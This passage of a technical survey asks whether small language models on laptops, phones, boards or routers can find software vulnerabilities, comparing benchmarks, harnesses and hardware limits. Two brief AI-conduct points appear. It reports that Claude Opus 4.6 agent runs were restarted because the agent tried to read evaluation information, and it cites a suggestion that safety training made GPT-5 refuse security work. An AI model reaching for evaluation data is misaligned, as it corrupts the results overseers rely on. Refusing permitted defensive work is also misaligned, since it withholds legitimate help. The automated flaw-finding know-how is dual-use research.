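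Kimi K2's results suggest how much AISLE helped the model by choosing which functions to show it. Given those functions, the model identified the FreeBSD flaw and explained much of the OpenBSD flaw. When it had to search the whole file, it found neither flaw in three attempts at each.

Press coverage tended to obscure these differences. According to the headline of The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, small open models found the bugs Anthropic had showcased. The article presents Vidoc's replication as further support, although Vidoc used two of the most capable models then on sale.

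### Models that fit on a laptop

Open-weight models range in size from those that can run on a phone to those that need a rack of graphics chips. At four bits per parameter, GPT-OSS-20b takes up about 10 GB, which fits on a good laptop, while DeepSeek R1 takes up about 335 GB and needs a server. GPT-OSS-120b, the only model that solved AISLE's OpenBSD test, uses few parameters for each token but still needs about 60 GB. All three are far too large for a router with 128 MiB of memory.

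SRLabs, a company that sells security reviews, ran the reading stage on a MacBook with 32 GB of memory. Many of its clients don't want their source code to leave their premises. Nohl's *Beyond Fable* reports on the models Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time, and Gemma4-26b, which uses 3.8 billion of its 26 billion. The targets were two web applications, a financial dashboard with about 150 source files and a voting site with about 85.

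| Model | Where it ran | Findings in the dashboard | Findings in the voting site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | laptop | 49 | 34 |
| Gemma4-26b | laptop | 17 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | cloud | 43 | 26 |
| GLM-5 | cloud | 49 | 19 |

Qwen finished each application in under 90 minutes without reminders from a person. But the numbers are from before anyone removed the false findings. Nohl writes that security testers and a team of developers checked the quality of the findings, but does not report what share of any model's findings were real. Qwen also misjudged some of what it saw. The voting site let people see ballot results without logging in, which GLM-5 rated critical and Qwen rated low. Qwen declared the site's one-time passwords secure three times where GLM-5 found real problems.

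The laptop did only part of the work. Claude, running in the cloud, planned the review from a file list and other descriptions of the application, wrote detailed instructions for each step, and merged the results at the end. Ordinary scanners supplied further leads. When SRLabs gave Gemma the whole job in one prompt, the model lost track of the instructions and returned incomplete results. A device working alone would need another source for the plan.

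The most complete search with an open-weight model used a large one. Niels Provos, whose account APNIC published, ran it with IronCurtain, an open-source framework that he wrote and hopes others will adopt. He had a personal reason to try it on the OpenBSD flaw, because he committed the faulty code in 1998. In IronCurtain, one agent keeps a journal of the investigation and chooses which specialised agent works next. Each agent starts afresh from the journal and other files, so none has to hold the whole investigation in memory.

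The framework used GLM 5.1, an open-weight model from Z.ai, to find an 18-year-old flaw in a widely used library and write a test that triggered it, without human steering. Provos then used Claude Opus 4.7 to work out how serious the flaw was. Five runs with GLM 5.1 averaged 27 million tokens each, compared with about 10 million for a typical Claude run. Each cost roughly the same as a run with Claude Sonnet, which cost $30. GLM 5.1 ran on Z.ai's own graphics chips. Provos also tried a smaller version of Qwen 3.5, but it could not run the workflow.

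The results Lbath and colleagues collected leave little doubt that large open-weight models can find flaws on their own. The remaining question for small models is how much of the gap a better harness can close.

### How much a harness can add

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) reports a larger comparison that Georgian, an investment firm, ran in the autumn. The firm used 24 combinations of model and agent software to search one web application for security flaws. The application routes requests to language models, and its flaws were not public when the search began. Each model checked its own findings. A model from a different family then reviewed those that remained, and a further step tried to demonstrate them in isolation. Together, the combinations found 265 confirmed flaws, of which the best combination found 160 in two runs.

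One experiment tested four models, first with a request of a few lines and then with detailed instructions and a map of how the program's functions connect. The table shows the average number of confirmed security flaws per run.

| Model | Short request | Detailed instructions | Detailed instructions and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, frontier | 80 | 86.5 | 80 |
| Composer-2.5, cheap but strong | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87 |
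| GLM-5.1, open-weight | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42 |
| Gemma 4 31B, small | 13 | 21 | 25.5 |

The fuller harness almost doubled Gemma's yield but did not improve GPT-5.5's. Even with every aid, Gemma found less than a third of what GPT-5.5 found from the short request. When added to the detailed instructions, the map helped only Gemma. Each setting was run only twice, and a model's yield from the short request could shift by a third between runs, so small differences in the table mean little.

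SRLabs found the reverse. Splitting a review into steps raised Claude's findings in the financial dashboard from 22 to 43, but raised Gemma4-26b's only from 12 to 17. SRLabs counted unchecked findings, while Galea Curmi and Wilde counted confirmed ones. Because of this and differences in the harnesses, it is unclear from these studies which kind of model gains most.

A better small model made more difference than any harness. In the same simple agent loop, Qwen 3.8 (27 billion parameters) averaged 96 confirmed flaws per run, while Gemma (31 billion) found 21. GPT-5.5, given the same instructions, found slightly fewer than Qwen. Qwen ran on rented servers, but a model of its size would fit on a laptop with 32 GB of memory. This is the strongest result so far for a model that small, and the failures of small models in April now look partly out of date.

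This result comes from a single web application, whose maintainers have not assessed the flaws. Results may differ for memory errors. Galea Curmi and Wilde also tested their original four models, but not Qwen 3.8, on 21 C and C++ files, each with a known flaw. With the map, GPT-5.5 found 15 of the flaws and Gemma found 5.

Hacktron's *Why Mythos Doesn't Matter for Us* reports a test of running cheap models repeatedly to find two flaws in oauth2-proxy, a program that handles logins for websites. Hacktron sells automated code scanning. All eight models it tested were closed. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite found the first flaw in nine of ten runs and the second in all ten, for about $3.70 a run. Opus 4.6 found the first in all seven of its runs and the second in five, for $79. Hacktron suspects it unintentionally tuned its prompts to the Gemini model, which it used during development.

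GPT-5.4 nano found the first flaw in one of ten runs. Hacktron points out that 20 runs would raise its chance of finding the flaw to about 88%, and they would cost $56. But nano averaged 78 findings a run, so 20 runs would produce about 1,560 findings, including duplicates, and someone would have to check which were real. Hacktron's prices exclude that work because it measured recall before its validation step.

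### Filtering, long reasoning and proof

Small models can spot a memory error when the evidence is close together. GPT-OSS-20b did so in isolated functions and in whole files of FreeBSD's kernel. How small models handle a suspected error afterwards is much less certain.

The results on filtering are mixed. GPT-OSS-20b stopped raising its false alarm on the repaired FreeBSD code once AISLE's scanner made it review its own findings. In the Georgian study, only 8.8% of the security reports that Qwen 3.8 kept failed the later checks, compared with 20.8% for Gemma. A strict filter can also reject real flaws. Across all 24 combinations, models rejected 1,232 of their own reports, and later review judged 680 of those to be true, though many duplicated a report the model had kept. Hacktron found large models more accurate at validating complex flaws. When AISLE had hundreds of candidates from a whole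 kernel, it didn't leave the final selection to the cheap model. Nobody has published the precision of a laptop-sized model in a search that large.

Long reasoning is a clearer weakness. Seven of the eight models AISLE tested failed to explain the OpenBSD flaw fully, even when given the function and a hint. The one that succeeded needs about 60 GB of memory. SRLabs relied on a frontier model to plan its review, and Provos's small Qwen model couldn't follow a long investigation.

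None of these groups reports that a small model proved a flaw by running the program. AISLE's scanner doesn't execute code, SRLabs asked for no demonstrations, and Galea Curmi and Wilde left proof to a separate step after the search. GLM 5.1 is the only open-weight model in these tests that triggered a new flaw by itself. Small models may be better at proving flaws than these results suggest, because hardly anyone here tested them on it apart from Provos, whose attempt failed.

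## Controlled comparisons of models by size

The groups that tried to repeat Anthropic's discoveries used different harnesses as well as different models, so a small model that failed in one group's test might have succeeded in another's. To measure the model's effect, researchers have to keep the tasks, tools, instructions and limits the same and change only the model. Differences in scores then come from the models or from chance, and repeated runs reduce the effect of chance.

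The differences still may not come from size. A large model from 2024 can score lower than a small one from 2026 because training methods have improved, and a capable model can score badly because its developer trained it to refuse security work. A fairer comparison uses several sizes from one series, since such models usually share a developer, a release date and much of their training. Two benchmarks from August and September 2026, VulnGym and VLoc Bench, allow comparisons both within a series and between different series.

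### Finding the right file

*Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) describes VLoc Bench, which has 500 tasks from 290 open-source projects. Each task uses a project's code as it stood just before the developers fixed a security flaw. The team, most of whom work at the network equipment company Cisco, tested 27 models. The open-weight ones ranged from 350 million to 753 billion parameters.

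A model receives only a description of one category of flaw, such as web pages that show one visitor's input to others without making it safe. The description comes from a public catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration, and contains nothing about the project. The model can list, search and read files, but it can't run the program. After at most 15 commands, it must name the files that contain the flaw or report that it found none. The correct answers are the program files, typically three, that the developers changed to fix the flaw.

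A model can go wrong by naming too few files or too many, so the benchmark combines precision and recall in one number called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the developers changed three files and the model lists two, one of which is correct. Its precision is 1/2 and its recall is 1/3, so its F1 is 0.40. If it lists 20 files, including all three correct ones, its recall is 1 but its precision is 0.15, so its F1 is only 0.26. An ordinary average of precision and recall would give the second answer 0.58, rewarding the model for listing as many files as possible. A model that lists no correct file scores 0.

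The next table shows each model's average F1 over all tasks and three runs. The last column comes from a second round, in which the models were given the fixed versions of the same projects and the right answer was to name no file.

| Model | Total parameters | F1 | Repaired projects in which it named no file |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | not disclosed | 0.229 | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not disclosed | 0.152 | 33% |
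| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 0.186 | 58% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 229 billion | 0.054 | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 122 billion | 0.091 | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 120 billion | 0.069 | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 0.012 | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 0.085 | 74% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 0.101 | 68% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 0.091 | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 20 billion | 0.070 | 72% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 0.043 | 81% |
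| Gemma 4 E4B | 4 billion | 0.034 | 85% |
| Granite 4.0 Micro | 3 billion | 0.000 | 86% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2 billion | 0.039 | 76% |
| Granite 4.0 1B | 1 billion | 0.000 | 100% |
| Semgrep's scanner | not a language model | 0.086 | 91% |

All of these scores are low. GPT-5.5 named exactly the right files in 10% of the tasks and at least one right file in 36%. In 38% of the tasks, no model named any of the right files. Models scored much higher on small projects. The average score across all models was about 0.60 for the only 20 projects under 100 kilobytes and 0.06 for those over 10 megabytes.

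Larger models generally did better, but with many exceptions. No general-purpose model under 10 billion parameters had an F1 score above 0.043, while most of those between 20 and 122 billion scored from 0.07 to 0.10. For 13 open-weight models, the correlation between F1 and the logarithm of size was 0.50, so size accounts for about a quarter of the variation in their scores.

The Qwen3.5 series gives a cleaner comparison. The score doubled between 9 and 27 billion parameters, then stayed level up to 122 billion. The 35-billion version uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, fewer than the 9-billion version, yet it scored twice as high. If this pattern is general, how much a model can store matters more for this work than how much it computes per token, which would make the work harder to do on devices with little memory. However, the evidence for this is only one pair of models.

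The shared harness also limited some models' performance. Qwen3.5-122B used up its commands without giving an answer in 66% of the tasks, and Llama 3.3 stopped after three commands or fewer in 75%. GPT-5 scored 0.048, half the score of the smaller GPT-5 Mini. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that safety training made GPT-5 more cautious about security work. A low score in the table therefore doesn't always mean that a model couldn't recognise the flaw.

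Semgrep's scanner, which follows fixed rules, scored twice as high as the best general-purpose model under 10 billion parameters. For this task, someone with a small computer would do better to install an ordinary scanner than a small general-purpose language model.

### Cisco's specially trained models

Small models did far better after specialized training. *Antares* (Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cisco trained three of IBM's Granite models, with 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, to find files that contain a given category of flaw.

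In the first stage, the models learned to imitate worked examples. About 72% of these were examples of security reasoning written by the much larger GPT-OSS-120b. Another 15% showed an agent searching code with terminal commands, and the rest were general research tasks. Cisco also trained the models to recognise when the outputs of two commands served the same purpose, such as file listings from two projects. This addition raised the smallest model's score after the first stage from 0.021 to 0.108.

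The second stage was reinforcement learning. Each model tried several times to find the flawed files in a project, and software compared its answers with the correct ones. Training then made the model more likely to repeat the choices from its more successful attempts.

| Antares model | F1 before training | After the first stage | After the second stage | Repaired projects in which it named no file |
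|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 0.001 | 0.108 | 0.135 | 1% |
| 1 billion | 0.000 | 0.188 | 0.209 | 1% |
| 3 billion | 0.000 | 0.198 | 0.223 | 3% |

Most of the improvement came from the first stage. After both stages, even the smallest model beat every general-purpose open-weight model except GLM-5.2, which is about 2,000 times its size. The 3-billion-parameter model scored about as well as GPT-5.5, which reached 0.221 at its default setting and 0.229 at its highest. Running all 500 tasks cost less than a dollar with the 3-billion-parameter model, compared with $141 with GPT-5.5.

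Cisco's claim that its 3-billion-parameter model approaches GPT-5.5 is therefore accurate for this test. But the test is much narrower than discovery, because someone searching a program for unknown flaws doesn't know which category to look for. The model also only has to name a file, which is the first stage of a search. It doesn't have to identify the faulty line, check whether outside input can reach it, or trigger the flaw.

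The results on repaired code are a more serious problem. Antares-3B named at least one file in about 97% of the projects whose flaw the developers had already fixed. This figure comes from the later paper on the benchmark, and the report on Antares omits this round. The training probably encouraged this behaviour, because every practice project contained a flaw and the reward discouraged models from declaring too early that there was none. Some of the files may contain other real flaws of the same category, which the benchmark cannot check. Even so, a model that names a file almost every time gives its user hardly any information about whether a flaw exists.

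Cisco's software for running Antares can check a project for many categories of flaw in turn, and the benchmark covers 147 of them. If Antares-3B named files equally often for each, a project with a single flaw would produce about 140 false leads. The rate could be lower for categories unrelated to the project, but Cisco's tests didn't measure it. GPT-5.5 wasn't much better, naming files in 72% of the repaired projects at its highest setting.

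Cisco's models also had an advantage because they were trained with the same kinds of tools and the same limit of 15 commands as in the benchmark, and their reward depended partly on overlap with the correct files. GPT-5.5 had no such training. Vijay and colleagues checked that the projects used for reinforcement learning didn't overlap with the benchmark, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers.

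The skill also carried over to SWE-Bench Verified, where a model reads a report of an ordinary bug and has to find the files that need changing. Antares-3B scored an F1 of 0.665, close to the 0.685 of a 4-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained for that kind of task.

Outsiders can check only part of this. Cisco has published the benchmark, and it offered the two smaller models to people it verifies as cyber defenders, according to Axios' *Cisco open-sources AI models for bug hunting* (2026). It did not release the 3-billion-parameter model, the one it compares with GPT-5.5.

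Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than GPT-5.5, at 0.284, when Vijay and colleagues gave it the same tasks in its own agent software with no limit on commands. This cost $1,658, and 12 runs had to be restarted because the agent had tried to read information about the evaluation. Antares-3B's score rose from 0.223 to 0.235 with a harness tuned to it. GPT-5.5 also beat Antares on projects over 10 megabytes, where a few text searches cover little of the code.

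The Antares models also differed by size. The 350-million-parameter model named an average of 4.2 files per task with 14% precision, while the 3-billion-parameter model named 1.8 with 30% precision. The two smaller models used nearly all their commands for text searches, while the largest used more than a third of its commands to read files. The smaller models seem to have made up for being worse at identifying the right files by naming more of them.

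### Following a flaw through a whole project

*VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) requires much more exact answers. It uses 184 published security advisories for 23 popular open-source projects. To reduce the chance that models had seen the answers in training, it includes only advisories from November 2025 to April 2026.

An agent has to find the place where outside input enters the program, the place where the flaw takes effect, and the path between them. An answer counts if both ends of the path are within five lines of the correct locations. In the earlier example of the 16-byte name buffer, the agent would have to point to the line that receives the visitor's name and the line that copies it.

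The agent also receives the advisory's title and description, which reveal that a flaw exists and roughly what it does, so this isn't blind discovery. A model that fails even with this help would presumably do worse without it.

Ji and colleagues tested Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, all running in Claude Code. They sorted the flaws by path length and classed those with paths of nine or more steps as hard.

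| Model | Easy flaws | Medium flaws | Hard flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | found some | none | none |
| Qwen3.5-4B | found some | none | none |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7 of 110 advisories | 1 of 31 | none |
| Qwen3.5-27B | best of the four | best of the four | 4 of 31 |

Larger models could handle longer paths, although the 4-billion-parameter model did better than the 9-billion-parameter one on the easy flaws. A flaw with a long path requires a model to track how data moves through many functions and files. Small models also had trouble with long reasoning when AISLE tested them on the OpenBSD flaw.

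Much larger models also failed to find the hard flaws. Ji and colleagues tried three of the stronger open-weight models, including the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.2, in Claude Code and two other agent programs. The numbers are counts of advisories found, out of 31.

| Model | Claude Code | OpenHands | MiniSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | not tested | not tested |
| GLM-5.2 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
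| MiniMax-M3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 7 | 5 |

The best combination of model and harness found 7 of the 31 advisories (about 23%). The results only weakly support Ji and colleagues' conclusion that the stronger models improved on Qwen3.5-27B. In Claude Code, the only harness in which all four models ran, Qwen did as well as GLM-5.2 and MiniMax-M3 and slightly better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The larger models beat Qwen's score only in harnesses where Qwen was not tested. With just 31 advisories, a difference of one or two could easily be chance.

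These scores probably understate how useful the models would be to a person. In about 30% of the failures on hard flaws, the agent found the right file for at least one end of the path but didn't identify the right line at either end. A human reviewer might still have found the flaw from there. Ji and colleagues didn't test any GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so the 23% score doesn't measure what the best models can do.

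### When the prompt contains the answer

In *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review* (October 2026), Akhond, Khatun and Uddin gave further training to three open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters. The best of them, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, correctly judged whether a function was vulnerable 4.8% of the time before the training and 96.6% of the time after it, which looks far better than any of the results above.

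But every prompt in this test already stated whether the code was vulnerable and gave the category of flaw and any available evidence, such as the lines where a program frees memory and later uses it. The model had to turn this information into an explanation in a fixed format, so that developers and software could check it. Akhond and colleagues state clearly that they measured explanation, not detection.

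Qwen2.5-Coder-7B improved mainly because the extra training made it give a verdict more often. Before training, only 150 of its 355 answers contained a recognisable verdict, even when the researchers ignored the required format, but it had copied the verdict correctly in 148 of those. After training, none of the three models gave a wrong verdict, and their only errors were missing verdicts.

In the part of the data that a scanner had labelled, 306 of the 335 "safe" functions were identical to functions labelled vulnerable, and only the information in the prompt distinguished them. A model that judged only the code, even perfectly, would have got one of each such pair wrong.

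In a small side test that comes closer to detection, Akhond and colleagues ran the trained Qwen model on five Linux kernel functions as they stood before security fixes, without giving it information about the fixes. The model classified all five as vulnerable and identified the right category each time, while an ordinary scanner flagged none. In two cases, the model's explanation pointed to the missing lock or overflow check that the developers later added.

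This suggests some real ability. But the test included no safe functions, so, like AISLE's first test, it can't show whether the model would have called everything vulnerable.

### What size buys and what training can replace

Special training can largely make up for a model's smaller size when the task is narrow and software can check the answers during training. Antares shows this for choosing files. *VulnLLM-R* (2025) reports a similar result for judging individual functions. Its small model, trained to reason about vulnerabilities, works with a harness that goes through a project function by function and collects the related code for each, so the model only has to decide whether the function is vulnerable. The model and harness together found 15 zero-days in the latest versions of five popular projects.

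This is stronger evidence of discovery than a benchmark score because the flaws were new and in real software. However, the harness handled much of the task by selecting what the model read and finding the connections between functions. An agent in VulnGym has to do both itself.

Size seems to matter more when a model has to run a long search itself. *vEcho* (2026) describes a system in which a language model acts as a security expert and directs its own analysis. Its developers also tried smaller models but found their reasoning too weak for the many steps involved. They compared these with GPT-4-scale models, so the result may not hold for the small models of late 2026. The Qwen 3.8 model that did well in Georgian's comparison is also newer than the Qwen3.5 models in VLoc Bench and VulnGym.

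Proving that a flaw exists is harder still. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) gives agents the type of flaw and the source files to review, and they must write an input that triggers the flaw. The targets include V8, the part of Chrome that runs the programs in web pages. The runs revealed two previously unknown flaws in V8, and Google paid $20,000 for one of them. But the open-weight models confirmed so few flaws that the researchers left those models out of their comparison of time and tokens per task.

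Neither larger size nor Cisco's training reliably prevented models from reporting flaws in repaired code. GPT-5.5 and Antares-3B had the best scores for finding vulnerable files in VLoc Bench and some of the worst on repaired code. A small model that proposes many files could still be useful if something else could check them with little effort, but an unattended device would have to check them itself.

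None of the studies above ran the experiment that would most directly answer the question about small devices. In that experiment, researchers would give a model with fewer than 4 billion parameters the current version of a real program, with no flaw category, description or preselected function, and let it do everything from choosing files to triggering a flaw. They would also count its false alarms and run it on repaired code. *Look Here, Then Decide* (November 2026) may come closest. It uses small models in a harness to find memory-safety flaws, and the models run on ordinary graphics cards, which are still far more powerful than the hardware in a router.

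## How much computing the search needs, and what small devices can supply

A graphics card and a router differ in how much data they can hold, how fast they can move it and how fast they calculate. Four formulas use these three quantities to estimate which models a device could run and how long a search would take.

### Four formulas

The memory a model needs is

M = P × b / 8 + K

M is the memory the model needs in bytes, P is the total number of parameters, and b is the number of bits that store each one. Dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes. K is the memory for intermediate results, which the model keeps for every token it reads so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. K grows with the length of the text. *Stream2LLM* (2026) calculates that K is about 4 GB for Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, at 32,000 tokens. At 4 bits each, the parameters also take up 4 GB, so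 a long text can double the memory the model needs.

The arithmetic for each token is

N = 2 × A

N is the number of operations and A is the number of active parameters. Each active parameter takes two operations, because the model multiplies it by a number and adds the result to a running total. The formula leaves out the work of comparing each token with those before it, so its result is too low for long texts.

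The speed of writing is at most

S = B / (A × b / 8)

S is the number of tokens written per second and B is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second. The part in brackets is the size of the active parameters in bytes.

The energy is

E = W × t

E is the energy in joules, W is the power in watts and t is the time in seconds. One kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules.

Reading and writing need separate formulas because different things limit their speed. When a model reads, the whole text is already available, so the device can process many tokens together. It loads each parameter from memory once and uses it for hundreds of tokens, so arithmetic takes up most of the time. When a model writes, each new token depends on the one before it, so the device has to load all the active parameters again for every token. It does only two operations with each parameter, so loading takes up most of the time.

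Suppose a device moves 17 GB a second from memory and performs 10^13 operations a second. For each token that a 3-billion-parameter model writes at 4 bits, loading the parameters takes 88 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.6 milliseconds. A processor ten times as fast would make almost no difference. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general rule that the achievable speed is either the peak arithmetic speed or the memory bandwidth multiplied by the number of operations per byte loaded, whichever is smaller.

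A device can partly get around the bandwidth limit by writing several answers at once, because it can use each load of the parameters for all of them. But each answer needs its own K, and small devices have little memory to spare.

*GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested formulas like these on two Apple computers and a desktop graphics card. The researchers adjusted each formula to the machine using some models, then predicted the speed of others. For writing, the average error was 13 to 36% with active parameters and 49 to 55% with total parameters, so active parameters are the right ones to count. The reading formula was off by about 20% on the Apple computers and by 108% on the graphics card. The researchers tested the predictions on only a few models and on no small boards. Reading times from these formulas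 are therefore only rough.

### A worked example

The following example is an original calculation, not a published measurement. A model with 3 billion parameters, all active, reads 100 million tokens of code and writes 10 million. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up 1.5 GB.

FreeBSD's kernel has 7.5 million lines, so at about ten tokens a line, reading it once takes 75 million tokens. AISLE's scanner read each file at least twice, so 100 million tokens is on the low side for a whole kernel, but it is generous for most other software. The median project in CyberGym-E2E would take about 6 million tokens to read once.

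A model with 3 billion parameters does about 2 operations per parameter for each token it reads, so reading 100 million tokens takes about 6 × 10^17 operations. At 10^13 operations a second, which is in the range of a modern phone's AI chip, that takes about 17 hours. At 10^11, a reasonable figure for a slow general-purpose processor, it takes about 69 days.

The Raspberry Pi 5 has a theoretical maximum memory bandwidth of 17 GB/s. At that rate it can load 1.5 GB about 11 times a second, so writing 10 million tokens one after another takes at least 10 days.

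The next table adds the energy, assuming 9 watts for the slow processor and 6 watts for the fast one, and varies the workload.

| Tokens read and written | 10^11 operations a second at 9 W | 10^13 operations a second at 6 W |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million and 100,000 | 19 hours, 0.17 kWh | 2.6 hours, 0.02 kWh |
| 100 million and 10 million | 80 days, 17 kWh | 11 days, 1.6 kWh |
| 1 billion and 100 million | 2.2 years, 172 kWh | 109 days, 16 kWh |

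Electricity is hardly an obstacle for a plugged-in device, since 17 kWh costs a few dollars. Time is a bigger problem. The slow processor spends most of its time reading, while the fast one spends more than 90% of its time writing. Writing time matters because many recent models reason at length before they answer. A model that wrote as many tokens as it read would need at least 102 days to write 100 million tokens, however fast the processor.

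But with the setup in the top row, either processor would read a small program of 20,000 lines five times in less than a day. Much of the software inside cameras and routers consists of programs about that size.

Data centres shorten the wait by scanning many files at once. Fort reports that AISLE's scanner needed about a minute for each file. At that pace, scanning the 35,000 files in FreeBSD's kernel one after another would have taken about 24 days, even on OpenAI's servers. The scan took 10 hours, so the scanner was processing nearly 60 files at a time on average.

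### Which models fit

The model must also fit in the device's memory. The next table applies the memory formula to three models at 4 bits per parameter. The smallest has 350 million parameters, like Cisco's smallest Antares model. The largest has 20 billion parameters in total and 3.6 billion active, like GPT-OSS-20b.

| Device and its memory | 350 million parameters (175 MB) | 3 billion (1.5 GB) | 20 billion (10 GB) |
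|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller, up to about 1 MB | no | no | no |
| Router or camera, 128 MiB | no | no | no |
| Single-board computer, 1 GiB | yes | no | no |
| Single-board computer, 8 GB | yes | yes | no |
| Single-board computer, 16 GB | yes | yes | yes |

The bottom right corner is the most interesting because GPT-OSS-20b found the FreeBSD flaw in most runs of AISLE's whole-file test, and a hobbyist's board with 16 GB of memory can hold that model with about 6 GB to spare. The model wouldn't be much slower than the 3-billion-parameter one. Its active parameters take up 1.8 GB, so at 17 GB/s it could write up to 9 tokens a second.

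The text a model is processing can still push it over the memory limit. *LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026) lists the dimensions of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and these give a K of about 28 KB a token. The FreeBSD file in AISLE's test has 1,653 lines, or roughly 17,000 tokens, so K would be nearly half a gigabyte. Together with 0.75 GB of parameters, that is too much for a board with 1 GiB of memory. Tummalapalli and colleagues limited the model to 2,048 tokens on every device they tested, enough for about 200 lines of code.

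A router falls far short of the memory and storage needed. If it has 128 MiB of memory and the current version of OpenWrt needs 64 MiB, about 67 MB remain. That would hold a 134-million-parameter model at 4 bits, with no room for any text. The 350-million-parameter model wouldn't fit even at 2 bits, where it takes up 88 MB. At 4 bits, it is also at least ten times too large for the 4 to 16 MiB of flash storage in Bormann's class.

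Some routers have a USB port, and a program can keep the parameters on a memory stick and load them piece by piece. The writing formula then uses the stick's bandwidth. At 30 MB/s, a typical speed for an older port, the 350-million-parameter model would write one token every 6 seconds, and 100,000 tokens would take about a week. This is possible in principle, but very slow even for searching a small program.

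Vijay and colleagues list "Mobile / IoT" as the intended use of their 350-million-parameter model. A phone or a single-board computer can hold it, but most Internet of Things devices can't. They report completing 500 tasks in about 15 minutes on an H100, a graphics chip for data centres.

Microcontrollers are even further from having enough memory. A typical one has about 128 KB of working memory and 1 MB of flash, according to *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025). *Neural Network Quantization for Microcontrollers* (2025) surveys current chips, which range from 2 KB of working memory to 32 MB on the ESP32-P4. Even the 32 MB chip has less than a fifth of the memory that the 350-million-parameter model needs.

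Some language models run on microcontrollers, but these models are tiny. *te-comp* (2026) describes software that runs an 8.3-million-parameter model on a $25 chip made for cars. The model writes about one token a second and can hold 96 tokens of text, or about ten lines of code. Even if the 350-million-parameter model fitted on this chip, it would take nearly 50 seconds per token.

The esp32-ai project runs a larger model, with 28.9 million parameters, at almost 10 tokens a second on an ESP32-S3. About 98% of the parameters are in tables. Most of these stay in flash, and the model looks up a single row for each token. Only 556,000 parameters form the core that processes the text. This design gets round the shortage of fast memory, and it might help larger models too. But the model only continues children's stories, using the vocabulary of a three- or four-year-old, and it can't answer questions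 or follow instructions.

### Measured speed and power

*Seeing at the Edge* (Liao, Kondle and colleagues, 2026) measured the speed and total power of a Raspberry Pi 5, with and without the Hailo-10H, an add-on AI chip. It also tested the Jetson Orin Nano, a small board with a graphics processor. *Cloud to Edge* (Renney, Trad and colleagues, 2026) tested the same boards and a $100 M5Stack module about 5 centimetres square. For phones, *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (Cai, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measured four recent models in more than 400 configurations.

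| Hardware | Parameters | Tokens written per second | Energy per token written | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXP microcontroller | 8.3 million | 1 | not given | *te-comp* |
| ESP32-S3 microcontroller | 28.9 million | 9.9 | not given | esp32-ai |
| M5Stack module | 1.5 billion | 2.6 | 0.57 J | Renney and colleagues |
| Raspberry Pi 5 | 1.5 billion | 8.1 | 1.16 J | Liao and colleagues |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with Hailo-10H | 1.5 billion | 22.3 | 0.43 J | Liao and colleagues |
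| Jetson Orin Nano, questions about images | 1.5 billion | 24.9 | 0.72 J | Liao and colleagues |
| OnePlus 15 phone, main processor | 3 billion | 30.5 | 0.21 J, chip only | Cai and colleagues |
| iPhone 16 Pro, after warming up | 1.5 billion | 23.7 | not given | Tummalapalli and colleagues |

These figures agree reasonably well with the writing formula. A 1.5-billion-parameter model takes up 0.75 GB at 4 bits, so a Raspberry Pi 5 could write at most 23 tokens a second, and it reached about a third of that. Cai and colleagues measured a bandwidth of 57 to 60 GB/s on a Xiaomi 15. At that bandwidth, a 3-billion-parameter model could write at most 40 tokens a second, and the phone wrote 27. Real writing times are thus about 1.5 to 3 times the formula's minimum.

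The Raspberry Pi read text faster than the slow case in the worked example. It took 0.8 seconds to read prompts that averaged 125 tokens, or nearly 5 × 10^11 operations a second. Longer texts would lower this rate somewhat, because the model has to compare each token with more earlier ones.

At these measured speeds, a Raspberry Pi 5 would take about 15 days to read the 100 million tokens in the worked example. *An Evaluation of LLMs Inference on Popular Single-board Computers* (2025) reports 2 to 5 tokens a second for 3-billion-parameter models on this board, so writing 10 million tokens would take another 23 to 58 days. The whole job would take five to eleven weeks and use 8 to 16 kWh.

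A smaller model would be much quicker. The same study found that models under 360 million parameters generate more than 20 tokens a second on a Raspberry Pi 5, so a 350-million-parameter model could do the whole job in about a week. But general-purpose models that small found almost nothing in VLoc Bench, and Cisco's specially trained small model named files in nearly every repaired project.

A good phone would finish faster than the Raspberry Pi. The OnePlus 15's AI chip read 815 tokens a second with a 3-billion-parameter model, and *Quant.npu* (2026) reports 970 for a different model of that size on a 2024 phone chip. If software used the AI chip for reading and the main processor for writing, which is what each does best, the OnePlus could finish the example in a little over five days. The phone's chip would use about 0.9 kWh, or some 45 charges of a 20 watt-hour battery, so the phone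 would have to stay plugged in.

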